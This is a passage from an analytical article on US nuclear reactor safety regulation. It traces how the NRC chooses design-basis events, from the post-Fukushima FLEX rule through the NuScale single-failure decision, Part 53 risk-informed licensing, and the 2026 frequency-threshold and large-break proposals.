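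Owners met the main order with portable generators, pumps and hoses, under a program known as FLEX. The industry also keeps spare sets of this equipment at two national centers, in Memphis and Phoenix. The approach is attractive because it does not depend much on the cause of the blackout. A crew with a portable pump, a source of water and somewhere to connect the hose can cool the fuel after a flood, a fire or something nobody has thought of. But the equipment has to survive the event, and people have to know how to use it.

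The Commission did not create the new legal category. NRC staff had proposed a reduced version that would mainly govern future rules. According to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2014), Chairman Allison Macfarlane supported the idea but worried that it would leave the shortcomings at existing plants unaddressed. Commissioner Kristine Svinicki opposed it because she thought a list of design-basis events, with new regulations as needed, had served safety well, and a new framework would take resources from more useful work.

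Svinicki could cite the speed of the 2012 orders, which is good evidence that the NRC can add to the list after an accident. It is weaker evidence that the agency would do so beforehand. The NRC knew before 2011 that its blackout rule ignored floods and had not changed the rule.

### The 2019 rule and the dissent

In January 2019 the Commission voted 3–2 to turn the 2012 orders into a permanent rule, section 50.155. The majority removed large parts of the version that NRC staff had drafted in 2016, including requirements for drills and certain training, and for dealing with the reevaluated hazards, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019). The expected cost fell from about $1.7 million per site in the proposed rule to $110,000, as reported in Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear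 Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*.

The majority's reasons were partly legal. The NRC's backfit rule generally prevents the agency from imposing new requirements on existing plants unless they are necessary for adequate protection or bring a substantial safety benefit that justifies the cost. According to *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2019), the memo recording the decision, the majority thought the 2012 orders already gave adequate protection. It found no basis for concluding that plants would be substantially safer if drills and training were written into the rule instead of left in guidance. The NRC would continue to review the new flood and earthquake estimates plant by plant and could order changes where necessary.

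Commissioners Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns dissented. In a letter to senators published by the NRC, Baran called the decision a "complete U-turn." He wrote that the Commission had repeatedly and unanimously found that plants needed to address the reevaluated hazards, and that nobody who commented on the proposed rule had questioned the need to protect the portable equipment from them. Burns found the decision especially troubling because the accident in Japan had resulted from a failure to act on new knowledge about floods.

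The Union of Concerned Scientists, in a statement quoted by Power Magazine, said that roughly two-thirds of US plants faced flood hazards beyond their original design. At Palisades in Michigan, the new estimate for flooding from intense local rain was more than 25 feet higher than the original design level. The industry's trade association replied that owners had already spent more than $4 billion on equipment for events beyond the design basis.

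The plant-by-plant approach is reasonable for walls and buildings, because sites differ and some of the new estimates were deliberately pessimistic. It is harder to justify for the portable equipment. That equipment is meant to work when an event has exceeded the design basis, but section 50.155 requires owners to protect it only against the hazards in the original design basis. The task force had warned in 2011 that this would not be enough for floods. At a plant whose owner has done only what the rule requires, one flood above the old limit could disable both the installed equipment and its portable backup, and the operators would have to wait for a delivery from Memphis or Phoenix.

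## NuScale and Part 53: replacing the single-failure assumption with risk analysis

The debate over the single-failure criterion is older than the NRC's post-Fukushima debate over which events to add to its list. A risk model can include double and triple failures, weighted by their likelihood, and can show that some single failures hardly matter. In 2019 the NRC let one applicant, NuScale, leave a particular single failure out of its analysis. In March 2026 the agency completed Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules whose design and analysis requirements do not include the criterion.

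### Doubts among the NRC's own staff

In August 1977, NRC staff explained to the Commission in SECY-77-439 how they applied the single-failure criterion. The NRC's *Application of the Single Failure Criterion to NuScale Power* (2019) recounts that they gave its objective as "promoting reliability through the enforced provision of redundancy." They asked analysts to consider only failures of components with a credible chance of failing, rather than every conceivable failure. They also left out some failures because the whole scenario would be too unlikely. Probability therefore already helped decide which failures analysts had to assume in the deterministic method, although nobody had to put a number on it.

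A check valve lets water flow one way and closes if the flow reverses. SECY-77-439 defines an active failure as one in a component that has to move to do its job. A check valve has to move, but the NRC staff classed its failure to do so as passive, so analysts did not have to assume that failure in the early part of an accident. The NRC later explained that the staff had considered it too unlikely to be credible.

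By 1994, operating experience suggested that check valves might be less reliable than engineers had thought, and some new designs relied on weak natural forces to move them. The Commission agreed that in those designs a check valve would count as active unless the applicant had test or operating data showing that it was as reliable as a passive component.

NRC staff considered broader changes in *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Alternatives to the Single-Failure Criterion* (2005), also known as SECY-05-0138. The agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed a draft, and its letter, *Draft Commission Paper on "Risk-Informed Alternatives to the Single Failure Criterion"* (2005), explains where the criterion requires too little. Redundancy alone may not protect a plant against common-cause failures, several independent failures, the loss of a support system, or multiple human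 errors. The NRC had added the rules on blackouts and failed scrams partly to address these weaknesses.

In other places the criterion requires redundancy that adds little safety. NRC staff used risk models of US plants to calculate how much each system's redundancy reduced the frequency of core damage, and the effect varied by a factor of 100. Removing redundancy greatly increased the frequency in some cases and barely changed it in others.

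The staff could continue to adjust the criterion one issue at a time, or adopt one of three alternatives. Under the first, plant owners could use a risk model to add or remove sequences in the accident analysis, as long as the combined frequency of all the excluded sequences was low. Under the second, the NRC would relax the redundancy requirements for systems with little effect on safety. The third, and most systematic, was to set reliability targets for each safety function, with stricter targets for functions that the plant needs more often.

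Reliability targets would make the required redundancy depend on how often an event occurs. Suppose a plant is allowed to lose core cooling at most once in a million reactor-years. After a disturbance that happens once in 10 years, cooling can fail on at most one demand in 100,000. After an accident that happens once in 10,000 years, it can fail on one demand in 100, so a single pump with that failure rate would be enough. If a tenth of pump failures had shared causes, three such pumps would all fail together about once in 1,000 demands, which is far too often for the common disturbance. The single-failure criterion requires two pumps in both cases.

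Reliability targets are harder to enforce than redundancy requirements. An inspector can check redundancy by counting pumps, but to show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000, the owner would need about 300,000 tests without a failure. The committee pointed out that the NRC would have to define "noncompliance" with such a target.

The staff recommended none of the three alternatives, and the committee agreed that it was too early to choose. In a 2006 notice, the NRC made the work part of a plan for a new set of rules, which would also have been called Part 53. A year later the staff concluded that such rules were not warranted at that time, and the Commission deferred them.

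### The valve that NuScale did not assume would fail

NuScale applied at the end of 2016 for certification of a small pressurized-water reactor. According to the NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023), one plant could hold up to 12 of these reactors, each producing 160 megawatts of heat, in a shared pool of water. Coolant circulates without pumps, and the plant needs no safety-related electric power, so it has no emergency diesel generators. The design therefore has fewer parts that can fail, but it depends heavily on the valves that remain.

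The applicant kept the usual seven families of events and adapted them to the design. The NRC's *Transient and Accident Analyses*, a chapter of its safety evaluation, mentions some events that would not be on the list for an ordinary pressurized-water reactor, such as a loss of the vacuum inside the containment and the accidental opening of an emergency cooling valve.

Emergency cooling relies on five main valves on the reactor vessel. Three let steam out into the containment, where it condenses, and two let the water back in. They should open only after the pressure in the vessel has fallen, because coolant would rush out if they opened at full pressure. Each main valve has an inadvertent-actuation block valve to prevent this. It works as follows:

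1. Pressurized water in a small control chamber holds the main valve shut.
2. To open the main valve, the plant vents this chamber through a trip valve and the block valve.
3. Electricity normally holds the trip valve closed, so it opens if the power fails.
4. If the reactor is still at high pressure, the block valve closes quickly and keeps the water in the chamber.
5. Once the pressure difference between the reactor and the containment has fallen, the block valve reopens, the chamber empties, and the main valve opens.

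The trip valves get their electricity from a direct-current system that is not safety-related, so the analyst had to assume in the accident analysis that the power was already gone. The trip valves would then open, and all the block valves would have to close.

In the most severe event on NuScale's list, one main valve opened by accident at high pressure. NuScale assumed that the block valves on the other four would all keep them shut. If one block valve failed to do so, a second main valve would open, and coolant would leave the reactor faster. NRC staff calculated that the fuel might then exceed its thermal limits and that peak containment pressure would be higher.

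NuScale argued that the block valve was similar enough to a check valve for its failure to count as passive, and that a qualitative evaluation was sufficient without reliability data. The staff disagreed because no plant had operated with a valve of this kind and testing had been limited. The valve had to close rapidly and seal fully on its first attempt after sitting in stagnant borated water, possibly while the water passing through it was flashing to steam.

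NuScale would design and test the valve to the usual engineering codes, but the staff did not think this was enough. They argued that if meeting the codes made a failure too unlikely to consider, plants would not need redundant emergency pumps either. This is a strong argument, because a component can meet a code and still fail, which is why the single-failure criterion exists.

In April 2019 the staff asked the Commission for a decision and recommended pursuing two options. One was to apply the criterion, which would require NuScale to redo its analysis, change the design or justify an exemption. The other was to consider how likely the whole scenario was, so that a very reliable power supply could make up for doubts about the valve. The Commission could also grant NuScale's request, but many of the staff involved believed this would weaken defense in depth.

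Judging the whole scenario requires a failure rate for the block valves, which nobody had measured. The single-failure criterion can be applied without one. An example with invented numbers shows how much the result depends on that rate. Suppose a reactor loses the power to its trip valves once in 100 years, and each of the five block valves fails on one demand in 1,000. At least one block valve then fails to close about once in 20,000 years. If the valves are ten times less reliable, this happens about once in 2,000 years, or about once in 170 years at a plant with 12 reactors.

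### What the Commission decided

On July 2, 2019, the Commission told the staff to review NuScale's accident analysis without assuming that a block valve failed to close. It considered this consistent with its safety goals, including those for how often a reactor may suffer core damage or release a large amount of radioactivity.

The risk argument rested both on the block valve's reliability and on NuScale's claim that the core would escape damage even if a block valve failed. NuScale counted the core as damaged only if the cladding went above 2,200°F, a much looser test than the fuel limits for this event. It had classed the accidental opening of a main valve as an anticipated operational occurrence, for which the rules allow no fuel damage. The Commission in effect accepted a chance of fuel damage because the damage was unlikely to lead to a serious release.

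That decision is reasonable if the fuel limits matter only for protecting the public, but other parts of NuScale's analysis also relied on the fuel staying intact. For example, the company had not analyzed the consequences of the reactor returning to power with damaged fuel, because it expected no fuel to fail in any design-basis event. A block valve failure could therefore put the plant in a condition that nobody had studied, even if the danger to the public was small.

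The decision also stretched the wording of the regulations. Appendix K still requires the analyst to assume "the most damaging single failure" of emergency cooling equipment. The staff concluded that NuScale had met this requirement without an exemption, because the NRC had kept some discretion over when to apply the criterion. As with passive failures in pipes, an applicant could not have learned of this discretion from the regulation alone.

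The NRC's *Integrated Risk-Informed Decision-Making for Licensing Reviews* (2020) records that the Commission also instructed staff to apply risk-informed principles beyond NuScale, in any licensing review where strict use of deterministic criteria is not needed for reasonable assurance of adequate protection. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance defines risk-informed regulation as evaluating how likely events are as well as their consequences. A reviewer who insists on the single-failure criterion may therefore have to explain what it adds.

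Doubts about the valves continued after the decision. World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review* reports that in July 2020 the advisory committee supported issuing the safety evaluation but asked for a chance to review the qualification of the emergency cooling valves. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Utility Dive that NuScale's wider use of exemptions was a way to cut costs by avoiding critical safety rules, and that the NRC had mostly let it. A company spokesperson replied that the rules were based on large plants with active safety systems, and that NuScale had shown the NRC its design's safety advantages.

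### Building the list from a risk model

NuScale started with a conventional list of accidents and removed one assumed failure. The Licensing Modernization Project, an industry-led effort, instead derives the list from a risk model. The Nuclear Energy Institute published this method as NEI 18-04. The Commission issued its decision on the method on May 26, 2020 (NRC, *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2019 Commission Papers*), and the staff endorsed the method soon afterwards in Regulatory Guide 1.233. It is for reactors cooled by something other than ordinary water, such as helium, molten salt or liquid metal, whose designers cannot simply reuse the accident list for water-cooled plants.

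The designer begins with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often accident sequences occur and how bad they are. Each sequence consists of an initiating event and the successes and failures that follow it. The model may contain thousands of sequences, so the designer groups similar ones into families and estimates a frequency and a radiation dose for each family. The frequencies are per plant-year, so if a plant has several reactors, the designer has to count accidents at all of them.

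The designer then sorts the families by frequency and compares the dose from each with a target.

| Class | Frequency per plant-year | Target dose at the site boundary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anticipated operational occurrences | More than 1 in 100 | 1 rem, and less for events expected more than once in 10 years |
| Design-basis events | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 | From 1 rem for the most frequent to 25 rem for the rarest |
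| Beyond-design-basis events | 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10 million | From 25 rem for the most frequent to 750 rem for the rarest |

"Design-basis event" here excludes anticipated occurrences, which the older rules included. On a graph of frequency against dose, the targets form a line that allows larger doses from rarer events. The highest dose on the line, 750 rem, would probably kill a person, so the method also limits the total risk from all sequences combined. Designers use the line to judge how much a sequence matters, rather than as a strict pass mark.

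Next, the designer decides which safety functions must work to keep the design-basis events within the targets, and chooses the safety-related equipment that will perform them. To derive the design-basis accidents, the analyst takes each design-basis event and assumes that all other equipment is unavailable, then calculates the dose using conservative assumptions and compares it with the 25 rem limit. The engineering consultancy Enercon describes deterministic safety principles and risk analysis as critical inputs to choosing the events, so the method does not rely on the risk model alone. The designer must also check that the plant has enough defense in depth.

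### A helium leak

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plant has one helium-cooled reactor, which has a coolant leak once in 50 years. Its ordinary cooling system fails on one demand in 20. A passive system outside the reactor vessel can carry the heat away instead, and it fails on one demand in 1,000. The control rods fail to drop on one demand in 10,000.

| What happens after the leak | Frequency | Class | Target dose |
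| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary cooling works | Once in 53 years | Anticipated operational occurrence | 1 rem |
| Ordinary cooling fails, passive cooling works | Once in 1,000 years | Design-basis event | 5 rem |
| Both cooling systems fail | Once in a million years | Beyond-design-basis event | About 480 rem |
| Both cooling systems fail and the rods do not drop | Once in 10 billion years | Below the cutoff | None |

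The failure of ordinary cooling after a leak is the only design-basis event in the table, so a design-basis accident starts from it. If the designer has made the passive system and the control rods safety-related, the analyst assumes that both work and leaves out everything else that might have helped, such as an ordinary filter on the air leaving the building.

Under the traditional method, the analyst would also have to look for a single failure within the passive system, such as a valve that does not open. The analysis would consider failure of the whole system only if one component could cause it. The new method does not require the analyst to assume a failure in the passive system for the design-basis accident, but the table includes the complete loss of cooling, with its own frequency and dose.

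The table is accurate only if the failures are independent. Suppose escaping helium damages the passive system in one leak out of five, and nobody has noticed this. Both cooling systems would then fail together about once in 5,000 years. This would make the loss of all cooling a design-basis event, and the target dose would fall from about 480 rem to about 15. The designer might have to protect the passive system or add another, but would see no reason to do so.

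A designer can also make a risk look smaller by dividing it into many accident sequences. Twenty sequences that each happen once in 4 million years are all below the cutoff, but together they happen about once in 200,000 years. Grouping similar sequences into families reduces this problem. The designer also has to look below the cutoff for cliff edges like the one at Fukushima.

### The Long Mott reactors

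In October 2026, NRC staff completed their review of a plant whose applicant used this approach. The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation Related to the Long Mott Energy, LLC, Construction Permit* (2026) covers four helium-cooled Xe-100 reactors in Calhoun County, Texas. Together they would produce 800 megawatts of heat and supply electricity and steam to a Dow chemical plant.

The chapter on accidents covers the probabilistic risk assessment first, then the methods for analyzing design-basis accidents. It also covers a "mechanistic source term," a radioactive release calculated by modeling the course of particular accidents. This approach lets the applicant take credit for the Xe-100's fuel, which consists of small particles with ceramic coatings that should retain most of their radioactive material even when very hot. But unlike the fixed release that water-cooled plants have to assume, a mechanistic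 release depends on the list of accidents, so the dose calculation leaves out any sequence that isn't in the model.

The staff recommended that the Commission make the safety findings needed for a construction permit. The preliminary design gave them reasonable assurance that the final design would conform to the design basis with an adequate margin. At this stage a risk model describes an unfinished design, so its accident sequences and their frequencies may change before the owner applies for an operating license.

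### What Part 53 requires

Long Mott Energy applied under Part 50, the older rules, so its review tests the risk-based method but not Part 53. The new rules in Part 53 are open to any type of reactor. *Design and Analysis Requirements*, Subpart C of Part 53 in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires applicants to perform a probabilistic risk assessment, "other systematic risk evaluations," or a combination. They must use the results, together with other engineering methods, to help choose which events to analyze, classify equipment by its importance to safety, and judge whether the plant has enough defense in depth.

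Under Part 53, a design-basis accident must be an event that could exceed the rule's safety criteria if nothing stopped it. The analyst follows it from start to a safe and stable state, using deterministic methods and conservative assumptions. The analysis may credit only safety-related equipment and human actions covered by the operating rules. This is close to the traditional method, except that the analyst does not have to assume that any safety-related equipment fails.

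The older method and Part 53 can therefore lead to different requirements for the two emergency pumps described earlier. Under Part 53, a plant with only one safety-related pump could pass the design-basis analysis, because the analysis would assume that the pump worked. The designer would need a second pump only if one was not enough to satisfy the risk evaluation or the separate requirement for defense in depth.

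In 2019, NRC staff had explained the reason for dropping the criterion when they compared NuScale's request with the Licensing Modernization Project. The project's method already considers single and multiple failures across a wide range of frequencies, so a separate rule about single failures is unnecessary. According to the NRC paper, this reasoning depends on a risk assessment of adequate technical quality, a quantitative assessment of uncertainty, and consideration of defense in depth. The staff refused to let NuScale rely on the argument partly because, as far as they knew, the company had not done such an assessment. Part 53 lets an applicant use other kinds of risk evaluation. The case for dropping the criterion is weaker if that evaluation does not estimate how often several failures occur together.

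Part 53 addresses several weaknesses that earlier accidents exposed. The risk evaluation must include human errors, which the definition of a single failure leaves out, as well as equipment failures. The design must account for reactors that share a site and for any systems they have in common, which mattered at Fukushima. Owners must update the evaluation at least every five years to reflect changes to the plant and data on its performance.

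The NRC (2026) received 152 submissions on the October 2024 proposal for Part 53, containing 915 comments. Two people sent more than a third of the submissions, so the total is a poor measure of how many people shared a particular view. The agency had specifically asked for advice on how to judge whether a probabilistic risk assessment is acceptable. That question matters more under Part 53 because an error in the assessment can now lead designers to leave out a pump, as well as produce a wrong risk estimate.

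### Counting double failures and missing others

The best argument for the change is that the single-failure criterion leaves out most of the ways redundant equipment fails. Unlike the criterion, a risk model would count the week of pump repairs in the earlier example. Risk models have also revealed neglected dangers before an accident did, as the 1975 study did with small leaks.

Risk models can also help designers avoid work that does little for safety. The 2005 finding that redundancy mattered 100 times as much in some systems as in others is good evidence that the criterion spreads protection unevenly. A designer who does not have to duplicate an unimportant valve can spend the money on something more useful, though the risk calculation does not guarantee that they will.

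NuScale's steam generators illustrate the main objection, that a new design can fail in ways its designers have not modeled. Each steam generator tube has a restrictor at its inlet to limit the flow of water. In an early version of its application, NuScale wrote that the restrictor "precludes" certain flow oscillations. In a later version, NuScale wrote that the restrictor reduced them to acceptable limits, and in the next, that it reduced the potential for them. NRC reviewers noticed the inconsistencies only after issuing an advanced version of their safety evaluation. NuScale had tested the restrictors in steady forward flow, but not in the oscillating and reversed flow that it now predicted.

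If a restrictor broke, it could damage several tubes at once. According to the NRC, this could disrupt the natural circulation of the coolant and interfere with the decay heat removal system and the emergency cooling system. NuScale had not included this failure in its accident analyses. The NRC concluded that the company had not shown compliance with several requirements on this point. It still certified the design in January 2023 and left the issue for a future applicant to resolve.

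This case is also evidence against the traditional list, because the accident was missing from a deterministic analysis, and applying the single-failure criterion would not have revealed it. But a risk model would also have omitted the accident if its builders had believed that the device prevented the oscillations. Worse, the model would have produced a low risk estimate, which reviewers might have used to justify removing other protection.

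Redundancy partly protects against such mistakes. Suppose an engineer estimates that a pump fails on one demand in 1,000 and decides that a second is unnecessary. If the true figure is one in 100, the plant will lose cooling on one demand in 100. With a second identical pump, it would lose cooling on about one in 925, even if a tenth of the failures had shared causes. The second pump helps most when the estimate is wrong, and estimates are least reliable for equipment that has never operated in a plant.

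It therefore makes sense to ask for more evidence when a risk model is used to remove a protection than when it is used to add one. An engineer who wants to add a double failure to the analysis only has to show that it could plausibly happen often enough to matter, while one who wants to drop a single failure has to show that nothing important is missing from the model and that the failure rates are about right. The NRC took this approach to check valves in 1994, when it asked for test or operating data before treating them as passive. The staff asked for the same kind of evidence about NuScale's block valve, but the Commission decided without it.

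## The 2026 proposal to set the list by event frequency

Part 53 is optional, so applicants can still use the NRC's older rules in Parts 50 and 52. In July 2026 the agency proposed changing those rules too. Under the proposal, an event's estimated frequency would largely determine whether a new applicant must include it in the design basis. That choice has mostly been based on a standard list and on judgment.

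The change is one of 17 in a 553-page package, by Power Magazine's count. It responds to Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The order directed the NRC to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" where feasible, so that safety assessments would focus on credible, realistic risks. When the NRC (2026) announced the proposed package on July 1, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the package "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism." The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on July 16, and the public had 45 days to comment.

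### Three categories of event

The proposal would add definitions of design-basis and beyond-design-basis events to section 50.2 of the regulations. That section currently defines safety-related equipment by reference to design-basis events, but does not define those events. Another section defines them, but only for testing whether electrical equipment can survive accident conditions. Applicants have therefore relied on Chapter 15 of the review plan, which the NRC says can be a poor fit for new designs. The new definitions would be mandatory for applications submitted at least 180 days after a final rule took effect, and optional for existing plants.

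The thresholds themselves are in a draft guide, DG-1454. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards describes its three categories in a letter of July 24, 2026:

| Frequency of the initiating event | Category | Analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Design-basis event | Traditional conservative methods, to show that safety-related equipment can cope |
| From there down to 1 in a million | Beyond-design-basis event | Realistic conditions and best-estimate methods, with credit for ordinary equipment that the event leaves working |
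| Below 1 in a million | Not credible | None, unless another regulation requires it |

For a beyond-design-basis event, the applicant must also evaluate the main uncertainties, look for cliff edges, and show that defense in depth and safety margins are adequate. An applicant could sometimes use the guide's qualitative criteria to rule out an event without calculating its frequency.

The frequency in the table is the upper 95 percent confidence bound, not the best estimate. Suppose engineers estimate that an event happens once in 50,000 reactor-years, but their upper bound is ten times as high. The guide would treat it as happening once in 5,000 reactor-years, making it a design-basis event. This rule is sensible because it keeps an event on the list when engineers are too unsure of its frequency to rule it out.

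Because the thresholds are in guidance, an applicant could justify different ones without asking for an exemption. The thresholds are therefore less fixed than they might appear from the executive order, since applicants and reviewers could still argue about what they should be.

Some events would stay in the analysis whatever their frequency. The existing rules on station blackout and failed scrams would continue to apply. The NRC at first considered making these design-basis events, but decided that experience had shown they did not need such strict treatment. Applicants would also still have to calculate the dose from an assumed release of radioactive material.

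After Fukushima, the Near-Term Task Force asked for a legal category of this kind, mainly to strengthen protection against severe events. The 2026 proposal would create one partly to reduce conservatism, and the NRC acknowledges that some events could drop out of the analysis altogether.

### The first fault and what follows it

DG-1454 sorts events by the frequency of the first fault, not of the whole event sequence. Suppose a disturbance happens once in 10 years and the plant then needs at least one of its two identical cooling trains. With the shared causes assumed in the earlier example, both trains fail on one demand in 925, so the plant loses cooling about once in 9,250 years. A pipe break this frequent would be a design-basis event, but the loss of both trains would not, because the analysis of the disturbance assumes that only one train fails.

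The NRC chose to apply the frequency threshold to initiating events because estimating the frequency of whole sequences would usually take a full risk assessment or something similar, which Part 50 does not require for this purpose. Applicants could use sequences if they preferred. Using initiating events keeps the analysis simpler, but the threshold then does not replace the single-failure criterion or address the multiple failures that criterion leaves out.

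The thresholds also apply to each reactor separately, so an event that is rare at one reactor is more frequent across a fleet. With about 95 reactors operating in the United States, an event just below the design-basis frequency threshold would happen somewhere in the country about once a century.

The lower threshold is easier to defend. Elsewhere in the package, the NRC would limit the total frequency of core damage to one in 10,000 per reactor-year when owners change their plants. An event that happens less than once in a million reactor-years would account for at most 1 percent of that limit, even if it always melted the core. But 50 such events could add up to half the limit, so the argument only works if there are few of them. As with accident sequences, the result also depends on how the applicant groups events, and DG-1454 includes guidance on this.

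### How much experience would be enough

Operating experience alone cannot yet justify either threshold. If an event happens at a constant rate λ per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in N reactor-years is e^(−λN). The upper 95 percent bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

λ = ln(20)/N ≈ 3/N

A regulator would need 30,000 reactor-years without an occurrence to lower the bound to one in 10,000, and 3 million such reactor-years to call the event not credible.

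| Experience with no occurrence | Upper 95 percent bound |
| --- | --- |
| 5,000 reactor-years, roughly the US total | 1 in 1,700 |
| 20,000 reactor-years, roughly the world total | 1 in 6,700 |
| 30,000 reactor-years | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million reactor-years | 1 in a million |

At its present size, the US fleet would need about 260 more years to reach 30,000 reactor-years. The world's roughly 440 reactors could reach that total in a little over 20 years, but would take almost 7,000 years to reach 3 million. If the event occurred once, the 30,000 reactor-year requirement would rise to about 47,000.

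Even with a fixed threshold, the answer also depends on the statistical method. Nuclear risk analysts often use Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior estimate. With one common prior that assumes very little, the bound is about 1.9/N instead of 3/N. For 20,000 reactor-years without an occurrence, the 3/N bound is one in 6,700, which is inside the design basis, while the Bayesian bound is one in 10,400, which is just outside it.

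World operating experience also comes from very different reactors. Decades of operation at a British gas-cooled plant help little in estimating how often a pipe breaks in an American pressurized-water reactor. A new design has no operating experience of its own, although some of its parts may have been used elsewhere.

Analysts therefore have to calculate the frequency of a rare event from things they can measure. If an event requires two separate faults, they can multiply the frequency of the first by the chance of the second. This can produce a very low estimate from modest data, but the estimate is reliable only if the faults have no hidden shared cause, unlike those at Browns Ferry.

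The record of meltdowns is a reason for caution. At least five large power reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl, and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years. This rate does not refute any particular estimate, especially since one tsunami caused three of the five meltdowns and the reactors differed greatly. But it counts meltdowns from any cause, including accident sequences that nobody had put on a list. An event that nobody has thought of has no estimated frequency, so a frequency threshold cannot add it to the analysis.

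### Moving the large pipe break

The package's treatment of the large pipe break is a good example of what has to stand in for missing data. A proposed section, 50.46a, would let owners move the largest breaks out of the design basis. Breaks up to a "transition break size" would keep the existing treatment, and larger ones would get a more lenient analysis:

| | Up to the transition size | Above it |
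| --- | --- | --- |
| Power from the grid | Lost | May be available |
| Single failure | Assumed | Not assumed |
| Equipment credited | Safety-related only | Ordinary equipment too, if workers can quickly supply it with on-site power |
| Realistic computer models | Must show a high probability of meeting the limits | May use expected conditions, with no allowance for uncertainty |

The plant would still have to cope with every break up to the complete rupture of its largest pipe, so an owner could not simply remove the equipment that deals with large breaks.

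To set the transition size, the NRC used a 2008 study in which a panel of experts estimated how often pipes of different sizes would break as they aged. The agency looked for the break size expected once in 100,000 reactor-years. For pressurized-water reactors, the cautious end of the experts' estimates gave a diameter of 6 to 10 inches. The NRC then raised the size to allow for uncertainty and for causes the panel had not considered.

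The NRC based the transition break size on the largest pipe attached to the main cooling loops, typically about 10 or 11 inches across on the inside. The main pipes are around 30 inches across, have much thicker walls, and in the panel's view were much less likely to break. The NRC would also count the transition break as a single opening, while the traditional large break is double-ended. The largest break in the design basis would therefore have roughly one-fifteenth of its current area.

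The frequency used to set this break size is ten times lower than the design-basis threshold in DG-1454. A break that happens once in 50,000 reactor-years would be beyond the design basis under the general guide but inside it under section 50.46a. The stricter threshold makes sense for an accident that has determined so much of the plant's emergency equipment, but the package does not seem to define "credible" consistently.

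### Why the NRC revived the rule

NRC staff sent the Commission an earlier version of 50.46a in 2010, but it never took effect. The NRC revived it partly because plant owners want to use fuel with higher enrichment and keep it in the reactor longer. In a 2006 test in Norway, researchers simulated a loss-of-coolant accident on a piece of fuel that had produced about 50 percent more energy per ton than current US limits allow. A large amount of fuel escaped when the cladding burst, and more than 40 percent of the fuel in the sample had turned nearly to powder.

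With the more lenient assumptions, an owner might be able to show that no fuel would escape after a large break. The NRC expects the change to eliminate or greatly reduce the calculated amount of escaping fuel. The fuel would be no less likely to crumble if a large break happened, so the case for using it would depend more on such breaks being rare.

Owners could also use the extra margin to raise reactor power, reduce the required number of accumulators, or give the emergency diesels more time to start. Slower starts could improve reliability, but changes such as higher power could increase the overall risk. The owner would have to show that any increase was very small.

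The NRC chose "very small" because a limit of "small" would always have let a plant pass the risk test, even if it could do nothing about a transition-size break or a larger one. Under the NRC's existing guidance, a "small" increase in core damage frequency can be as much as about one in 100,000 per reactor-year, which is also the estimated frequency of a transition-size break. Frequency alone would have justified giving up the protection entirely, so the NRC added a tighter risk limit and kept the requirement to cope with such breaks.

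Section 50.46a would also leave the 2,200°F limit on cladding temperature to guidance. Framatome, a reactor and fuel company, had suggested more general criteria that could apply to new types of fuel, and the NRC largely adopted them. The proposed rule would require that the fuel stay in a shape that water can cool and that cooling continue for as long as the fuel needs it. Each new cladding material would no longer need an exemption, but the regulation itself would no longer contain a number that an outsider could check. The NRC asked commenters whether this approach would provide enough certainty.

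### A frequency that depends on inspections

Almost 20 years after the study, the NRC checked whether the panel's estimates were still valid. It ran computer models of cracks growing in four kinds of pipe, consulted its own specialists, and questioned two members of the panel. It also compared operating experience from 1970 to 2004 with experience since then. The results all supported the estimates or suggested they were too high.

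The check is reassuring, but it could not test the frequency of large breaks directly because the only ruptures of this kind on record are a few in pipes less than 2 inches across. The NRC instead counted cracks, thinning walls and leaks, then used models to estimate how often they would lead to a break.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the models contribute. Suppose inspectors find a serious crack in a large pipe once in 200 reactor-years, and a model predicts that one such crack in 1,000 would break the pipe before anyone found it. Large breaks would then happen once in 200,000 reactor-years. Experience can support the frequency of cracks, but the fraction that break the pipe comes mostly from the model. If that fraction is actually one in 100, large breaks happen once in 20,000 reactor-years and belong in the design basis under section 50.46a.

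The estimates also assume that owners keep inspecting their pipes, typically once every 10 years. Industry engineers are trying to use risk arguments to justify fewer inspections, and the NRC says the effect on break frequency is unknown. An owner could therefore cut back inspections because breaks are rare, and this could make breaks more common. To prevent this, section 50.46a would require owners to inspect a sample of the welds in pipes larger than the transition size, choosing the welds most likely to fail.

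Earthquakes are harder to cover with a general estimate. In an earlier study, the NRC found that even a very rare earthquake would directly break a large pipe only if the pipe already had a large crack, about 30 percent of the way through the wall and 145 degrees around the pipe. But an earthquake could also break the supports of a pump or steam generator, which could then pull a pipe apart. The NRC studied two plants and estimated the frequency of such indirect breaks at about one in a million per year.

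It warned that other plants could be worse, and the seismic estimates owners submitted after Fukushima have raised the estimated hazard at some sites. Each owner would therefore have to assess its own plant. Newer designs, such as Westinghouse's AP1000, would need their own transition size, with a justification, because the original panel did not consider them.

### Replacing the ejected control rod

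Another part of the package concerns sudden increases in the chain reaction. In a pressurized-water reactor, if the housing around a control rod's drive mechanism breaks, the pressure inside can shoot the rod out of the core in a fraction of a second. In a boiling-water reactor, where the rods enter from below, a rod can come loose from its drive and fall out of the core. General Design Criterion 28 requires applicants to consider these accidents, but the NRC would let them propose and justify a different accident.

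This is reasonable for a reactor that works at low pressure, where little would push a rod out, or one that does not use rods of this kind. Requiring the usual analysis could distract the designer from whatever would cause the worst surge in that reactor. But naming an accident also prevents the applicant from leaving it out by arguing that something milder is more realistic. Under the proposal, NRC reviewers would have to judge whether the replacement was severe enough, and they might have little experience with a new type of reactor.

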